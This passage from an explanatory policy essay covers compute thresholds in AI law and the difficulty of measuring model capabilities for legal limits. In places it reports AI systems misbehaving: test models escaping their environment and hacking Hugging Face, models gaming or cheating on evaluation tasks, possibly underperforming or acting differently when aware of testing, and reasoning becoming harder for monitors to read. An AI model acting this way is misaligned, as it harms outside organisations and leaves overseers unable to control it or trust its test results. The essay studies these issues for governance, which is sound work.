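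The choice of cases makes limits look more fragile than they are. Encryption, GPS and satellite images are famous because companies, officials and activists fought over them in public and left many records. Few people write histories of the speed limiters on European lorries, or of the hundreds of figures for valves, lasers and machine tools on export control lists. A fairer test would be to follow a random sample of the numbers on the 1996 Wassenaar list to the present.

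Even that test would need care, because a limit can remain in law long after it stops restricting anyone, as the 56-bit encryption threshold has.

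## How have the compute thresholds in AI law held up?

The compute thresholds in AI law date from 2023 or later, and some of the strongest models already fall below the main American one. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law. The company wants to lower the threshold to 10^25, which critics say would burden small developers. The thresholds still make it easy to exempt the great majority of models, but they no longer identify the most capable ones well.

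### Counting the operations

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

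training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 4% below 10^26. With 50,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, this would take about eight weeks.

California counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. If the developer then used 5% more compute for reinforcement learning, the total would rise to 1.008 × 10^26, crossing the threshold. Cutting the training data from 40 to 38 trillion tokens would bring the total back under the threshold, probably with little effect on quality.

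The formula should include only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Many recent models use a small part of their network at a time. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

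Developers know all these figures but usually keep them secret from competitors. Outsiders have to guess from chip purchases, prices and how fast a model answers.

### The EU's two thresholds

Counting compute is the most common way for laws to define a frontier model, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an American think tank's explainer. The main thresholds are:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Duties above it |
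|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notifying the Commission, testing for and reducing serious risks, incident reports, security |
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests |
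| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Incident reports and published information about new models; for companies with revenue above $500 million, also a public safety framework |

The 10^23 figure comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission chose it as roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, which would be about 17 trillion tokens by the formula above. To count as general-purpose, a model must also be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. Even then, the figure is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its developer used.

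The AI Act itself sets the 10^25 FLOP threshold. When negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, it covered OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training compute outsiders estimated at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and probably Google's first Gemini model. The threshold therefore matched the most advanced models of the time, but nobody had shown that models became dangerous at that amount of compute.

The Act has several ways to correct a wrong classification. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on criteria that include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. For example, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

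The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law. It does this by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the figure.

### From the White House to the states

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main threshold at 10^26 FLOP, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. No known model had reached it, so the order would let the government learn about the next generation of models before they appeared. The order set a lower threshold for biological models because of the worry that a small, specialised model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

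California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, used the same compute threshold. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he questioned whether a law should depend on cost and computation instead of a system's actual risks. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which imposes lighter duties but keeps the 10^26 threshold.

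The revenue test in SB 53 resulted from bargaining. According to a California Assembly analysis, a committee added a $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups. A later Assembly analysis reports that the bill's sponsors raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' objections. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and removed the Attorney General's power to make certain adjustments by regulation.

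California's threshold is harder to change than the EU's because any change needs a new law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the thresholds still suit the technology (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but it can only advise.

SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report on putting the law into practice. The laws in all three states centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

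New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's SB 53. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a version that combined 10^26 FLOP with a training cost of about $100 million, but also covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million. The $5 million figure was aimed at distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Distillation can transfer much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute, so a threshold that counts only the small model's training will miss it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. A Michigan bill based its threshold on spending alone.

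Incident reporting deadlines still differ between these laws. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the RAISE Act allows 72 hours, while SB 53 and the EU's code of practice set deadlines that depend on how serious the incident is.

### The case for a first filter

Most of the debate over compute as a proxy dates from 2024, when the largest models were generally also the best. That year, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* defended compute as a first filter.

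Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the autumn of 2024, makes the practical case for keeping compute thresholds. Tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, and without some filter, a government would have to require them for thousands of models that obviously pose no such danger. Startups would suffer most. Among the obvious alternatives to compute, the number of users and the harm a model has caused become clear only after release, and spending is, according to the article, a poorer guide to performance.

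The article proposed setting a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the amount expected for GPT-5, then testing every model above it. If the tests found nothing dangerous, officials could raise the threshold for the next generation. This assumed that new abilities would appear first in the largest models. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 seemed to support the assumption, since they came from four companies but used similar amounts of compute and had roughly similar abilities.

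The article also argued that developers were very unlikely to hide large training runs by spreading them over many sites, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This argument is reasonable for runs that expensive but weaker for cheap ones.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a model less than a year older with more than 20 times as many parameters.

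Hooker's examples showed that a fixed compute threshold would become outdated, but they did not refute the case for using compute as a filter. A small new model could beat a large old one while the largest new models still beat both. A regulator who only wanted to find the leading models could keep updating the threshold.

That defence weakened in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's earlier and less capable model. OpenAI had apparently gained more from reinforcement learning than it would have from a larger pretraining run. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

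Transformer's article had anticipated something like this after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for answering questions, or adding a clause to cover models whose capabilities match those of models above the threshold. It called the clause "a bit of a fudge". California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning compute but has no capability clause, so it doesn't cover a model trained with under 10^26 operations, however capable the model is.

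### How many models are above the thresholds

Forecasters expected the number of covered models to grow quickly. In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicted that by the end of 2028, 45 to 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP and 103 to 306 would exceed 10^25.

By then, the lower threshold no longer covered only a few models. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, compared with one or two when the EU chose the number.

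Far fewer models exceeded 10^26. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment cited outside estimates that only a few had done so, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to cross the threshold soon. It also noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

A precise count for 2026 would require data that companies do not publish. Outside estimates can also be badly wrong, as Anthropic's disclosure showed.

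### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated the compute used to train the company's Claude models. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026), most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with considerably less. They included models that had advanced the state of the art.

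McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI took on more of the research, even without much larger training runs. McCandlish thought compute still mattered, but that regulators should also look at what a model can do and how much it accelerates AI research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day, gives the company's figures for pretraining loss, another possible basis for limits.

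The total apparently includes all stages of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, links to McCandlish's clarification that it covers reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. SB 53 counts those stages too, so a model under 10^26 on this measure is not a frontier model under California law, and SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a report when it releases such a model.

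In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of AI training, acknowledged having estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov now thinks some of them used less than 10^26, while Anthropic's largest models probably used more. If so, a careful outsider overestimated the compute of some models by a factor of at least three and wrongly placed them above the legal threshold.

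Anthropic has not published a list of which models fall on each side of the threshold, and its statement covers only its own products. But the company had little reason to make the statement up. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information would help competitors, and the disclosure strengthens the argument for regulating more of Anthropic's own models.

The post also calls the news very bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing facilities. If a leading model needs less compute than people thought, a secret project can build one with fewer chips. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and guessed that matching one of Anthropic's largest models would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

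### The proposal for 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it regarded the threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. That month it also published a framework that would let the government block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

By October Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The bill thus follows the two-stage approach that Heim and Koessler favoured, using compute to choose which models to watch and likely harm to decide whether the government may intervene.

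David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to the bill's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) notes that the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models.

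Sacks is right that many companies could afford to cross 10^25 operations. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of that size would take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded startup can raise. The cost will fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold will cover more small companies each year.

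Anthropic's disclosure makes the comparison with 10^27 less convincing. Some models that advanced the state of the art in 2026 used less than a tenth of that much compute. A threshold close to 10^27 would exempt small companies but also miss most of the Claude models released that year.

A fixed threshold can therefore become both too strict and too lenient. More ordinary models exceed it as chips get cheaper, while better algorithms let more capable models stay below it. Lowering the threshold would cover more of those capable models, but also more ordinary ones. A revenue test like California's can protect startups, though it would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model.

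Anthropic has an interest in the outcome too. Some critics accuse it of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", in the words of an open letter quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10^25 would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds. That is plausible for the number of models covered, but it doesn't answer Sacks's point about cost, since a company of Anthropic's size can easily pay for the paperwork.

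### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

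The law's definition of harm was probably enough to exclude the incident. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
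- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

*Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer on the law, describes a catastrophic risk as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A break-in that exposes a company's data can be serious and still fall far short of that. Only the fourth form could plausibly have applied, and it requires both deception of the developer and evidence of a much larger danger.

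McCandlish instead blames the compute threshold, arguing, according to 凤凰网, that relying on 10^26 operations alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. If the models had used less compute than that, SB 53 would not have applied to them. But McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, and OpenAI has not published the figures. The threshold may have been a second reason, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

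The changes OpenAI requested in August also suggest that the definition of harm is the problem. The company asked California to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to have developers monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover a hack like the one in July even if nobody died. Constantin's account of the request does not mention a lower compute threshold, and a lower threshold alone would not have made the hack reportable.

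Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047, according to Pho. That bill used the same 10^26 figure but defined incidents more broadly. Developers would have had to report a model's unrequested, autonomous behaviour within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It is debatable whether the July hack would have met that test, but the test did not require an injury.

### California's November recommendations

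On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for much stronger rules. Under the proposals, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards instead of letting each company write its own. Independent testers would examine models during training and development as well as after release, which would help with cases like the July hack. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and prepare verified ways to shut their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

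California already has part of a system for outside checks on AI. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

The most unusual recommendation is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Companies would probably fight a cap harder than SB 53's compute threshold, because a cap would limit what they may do, while the threshold only triggers legal duties.

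Officials would also need to choose what to measure. The size of a single training run would be a poor choice, because a company could automate its research through many small experiments that each stay under the limit. Hashim and colleagues mention a possible law that would cap the share of a company's compute used for research and development. An inspector could in principle check that share from records of how the company uses its chips, but would have to decide what counts as research. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January 2027.

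## Can an AI capability be measured well enough to carry a legal limit?

Tests can place an AI model roughly among other models and can sometimes prove that it has a dangerous ability, but they cannot yet reliably show that a model falls just below a limit. Companies that set capability thresholds for themselves avoid this problem by describing the thresholds in words and letting their own executives decide. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a numerical threshold instead, based on a model's error in predicting text. Anthropic replied with data in which that measure ranked a weaker model above a stronger one.

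### The companies' own thresholds

The table compares the capability thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set for help with biological weapons, as worded in their policies from the first half of 2025.

| Company | A model crosses the threshold if it | Main tests | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use such weapons | Questioning by experts, knowledge tests, trials with and without the model | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Stronger protection against theft, filters that block dangerous answers |
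| OpenAI | gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Automated tests, then closer studies | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind | gives someone with few resources a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | Early-warning tests, with an alert level below the threshold | Internal safety councils | Stronger security, and a written safety argument before general release |

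"Counterfactual" here means compared with what the novice could do without the model. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

None of these thresholds contains a number. People can reasonably disagree about whether the same test results show "significant" or "substantial" help, and employees of the company that wants to release the model make that judgment. The company can also rewrite the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

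In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. In one trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the company's system card, those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. The groups had only about ten people each, so each average had a margin of plus or minus 13 points. Within those margins, the model could have raised the average score by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. Anthropic had ruled out the threshold for earlier models but concluded that it could no longer do so. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent two months later.

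Adding filters is sensible when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, because filters inconvenience few customers, but the same uncertainty would be much harder to defend as grounds for a ban. Safeguards also help only when they are on, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for 11 months in its work with contractors, covering 133 million exchanges.

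### What pretraining loss measures

A language model first learns by predicting text one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a passage is

loss = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose it gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, so the loss is 1.07. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 2.9, meaning that the model was about as uncertain as someone guessing among three equally likely tokens.

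Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting text, measured before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for using it to compare developers. He points out that a good predictor is also a good compressor, since a file takes up less space if likely continuations get short codes. In his view, most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to compress a huge body of text, and later techniques mainly put that intelligence to use.

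Loss has practical advantages over ordinary tests. It summarises broad ability in one number and has no maximum score that models soon reach. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, so it could give early warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the testing organisation METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

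OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had reached 0.732. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

Pachocki therefore proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would voluntarily agree not to cross a limit until they met a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, so the limits would loosen as safety research advanced. One possible milestone is developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

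A shared limit needs a shared measure, which the published figures do not provide. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln(p) adding up to 90 for each. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6.

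Two companies' perplexity scores would be comparable if both companies used the same passage and divided the model's total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could create a suitable set of texts fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the texts secret, because a model that had trained on them would predict them too well.

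Even OpenAI's own series may not be consistent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, suggests that the figures may not correct for a change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in how OpenAI split text into tokens. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, praised OpenAI for releasing the data and published Anthropic's own loss figures. But he argued that loss would make a poor limit, mainly because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the progress since 2024. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the figures below. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Losses can be compared only within a company, because each company uses its own texts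 and units.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The three Claude models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

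The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 also holds on the public version of the index, which Epoch AI runs. It scores GPT-4.5 at 137.6 and o3 at 147.1, and their error ranges do not overlap. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A regulator could therefore take a low loss as evidence that a model is capable, but not a high loss as evidence that it is safe.

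Loss is a better measure of capability when a company's later training changes less from one model to the next. 凤凰网 gives the loss and index score of seven Anthropic models from the second half of 2026 or shortly before, three of them unreleased. Ranking the models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by index score, except that one neighbouring pair is swapped. The best of them, an internal model from November, had a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3, against 0.237 and 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. So a company can use loss to forecast the capability of its own next model, as Kaplan recommends.

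The relationship between loss and capability still changes over time. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models improved enormously. METR found that in 2026 the loss was falling several times faster than before, while the rise in the capabilities index had not sped up nearly as much. A regulator who based a limit on the relationship in one period would set it wrongly for the next.

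Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a company could change the final steps of pretraining, or train the model on a task slightly different from predicting the next token, at little commercial cost. To lower its score on a capabilities index, it would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the tests. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. It would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might pass for ordinary engineering.

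### Would a loss limit push companies towards riskier training?

If companies could not improve pretraining beyond a certain point, they would have more reason to train smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training. A badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or break rules, and the model learns more from that mistake when the training is more intensive.

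Anthropic offered some evidence from four models that went through the same later training. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better:

- Claude Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Claude Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Claude Fable 5.2: 2.67

Models that had stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this finding preliminary, and it is weak evidence for a policy because it comes from four models from one company. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better in the audit than it would elsewhere.

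OpenAI is concerned that models with stronger pretraining may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where monitors cannot read it. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI has found such a trend, but expects the monitors to improve along with the models. Neither company has shown which risk is greater.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit, as one measure among several. They think today's pretrained models are plausibly already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke the limit. But they consider an imperfect standard better than none, because companies could amend it.

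Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including a capabilities index for the finished model.

### Capabilities indices

A capabilities index can compare two models that have never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark, or standard test, a difficulty D and a slope α. It then assumes that

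score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model's predicted score follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100% as its capability rises relative to the test's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model three units above scores 95%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

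The units on Epoch AI's capability scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a legal limit of 150 would in effect mean "as capable as GPT-5". Equal steps on the scale may not be equal gains in ability, because the size of a step depends on the assumed curve.

For the leading models of 2026, the 90% interval is about 3 points either way. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, so 3 points represent about two and a half months of progress. GPT-5.5 Pro also scored roughly 3 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out seven weeks earlier. Some models have much wider intervals, such as the Chinese model Qwen3-Max, whose interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8.

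A model's score can also change after its release. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 140.5 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 143.0 in a later edition of the index, because new results alter the estimates for every model and test. If the law set a limit of 142, the same model would have been below it at first and above it later.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true. Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test that involved images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse. Two models with the same index score could therefore differ a lot in their knowledge of virology, which matters more than the score to a regulator worried about pathogens.

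A test can no longer distinguish well between models once they get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. With a slope of 1, a model that improves from three to four units above a test's difficulty raises its score only from 95% to 98%, and a few badly written questions can hide that gain. Adding harder tests lets the index measure stronger models, but at first few models do well on them. Ho and colleagues warn that this makes estimates of the new tests' difficulty uncertain and probably too high. The index is therefore least certain about the newest and strongest models, which a threshold is meant to identify.

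### Time horizons

METR measures ability in a unit that is easier to understand, the time a task takes a skilled person. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to the success rate as task length increases. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model can work for two hours or needs that long.

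Time horizons and index scores broadly agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Under their conversion, an error of 3 index points changes the horizon by a factor of about 1.6, so a model with an estimated horizon of 10 hours might have a true horizon of 6 or 16 hours.

METR's own error ranges are even wider when it has too few long tasks to find out where a model starts to fail. In November 2025, for example, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Regulators could not have said with any confidence whether that model exceeded a legal limit of eight hours. Making longer tasks is expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

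These measures are better for following a trend than for judging one model, because errors in individual scores partly cancel out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the ECI and the time horizon. Even a trend needs enough data to be reliable. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, and saw signs of faster growth based on only six models. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a later update put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months.

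### Tests for particular dangers

A regulator worried about pathogens or hacking could test a model directly for dangerous abilities in those areas. The results would be more relevant than an index score, but they still wouldn't measure the harm itself.

In biology, the cheapest tests have the model answer questions. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test about solving practical laboratory problems. This shows that the model has rare knowledge, but a beginner would also need manual skill to do the work. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with access to mid-2025 models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and later models may help more. Such trials have to use harmless substitutes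 for dangerous pathogens, and they take months, so a company could hardly repeat them for every release.

Cyber tests give clearer positive results. A model that breaks into a test system can break into that kind of system, and the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 showed that such abilities also work outside a test. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have needed a different tool or another hour. Success may also exaggerate the danger, because many practice systems have nobody defending them.

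Automated AI research is the hardest danger to test for, because it concerns the pace of a company's progress as well as what one model can do. Anthropic looks for a change in how fast scores on its capabilities index rise. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes, traces this method to the evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. That model scored 5.8 points above the trend line for Anthropic's earlier leading models. The line had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released afterwards, was only about a point above the line.

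A jump like that may have come from AI speeding up the research, but the company may also have trained a larger model or had a good idea. To tell these causes apart, an inspector would need to know what the staff would have achieved without AI, which even the company can only estimate.

### Abilities that testers miss

Testers can measure only the abilities they manage to bring out of a model, a process called elicitation. A better prompt, more attempts, or access to a search engine or a programming tool can all raise a model's score. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 an index score of 177.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but it tested its own model in the best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. The one-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that Claude is the more capable model.

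Outside testers usually have less time and access than the developer. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on that model's 2024 release, argued that evaluators with shallow access might miss dangerous abilities that users would find later. Users have years to experiment and can use techniques developed after the tests. Incomplete elicitation always makes a model look less capable than it is, so averaging more tests of the same kind will not remove the error.

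Contamination inflates test scores. If the test questions were in a model's training data, the model can recall the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Keeping the questions secret helps, but each run on a company's servers exposes them to that company.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, or perform below their real ability. Before GPT-5's release, METR looked for this by using AI to review the model's written reasoning, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review also found many cases of cheating on the tasks, which can make a model look more capable than it is. METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how the company had trained and tested the model.

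This kind of check depends on models writing down their real reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is somewhat harder to read, and Pachocki expects that as loss falls, such audits will deteriorate further and models will become more aware of tests. In its August report, Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong hidden capabilities, but it lists that possibility among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that the models are more aware of tests than it has detected. Testing is therefore likely to be hardest for the models that regulators most want to test.

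### A score of 148 against a limit of 150

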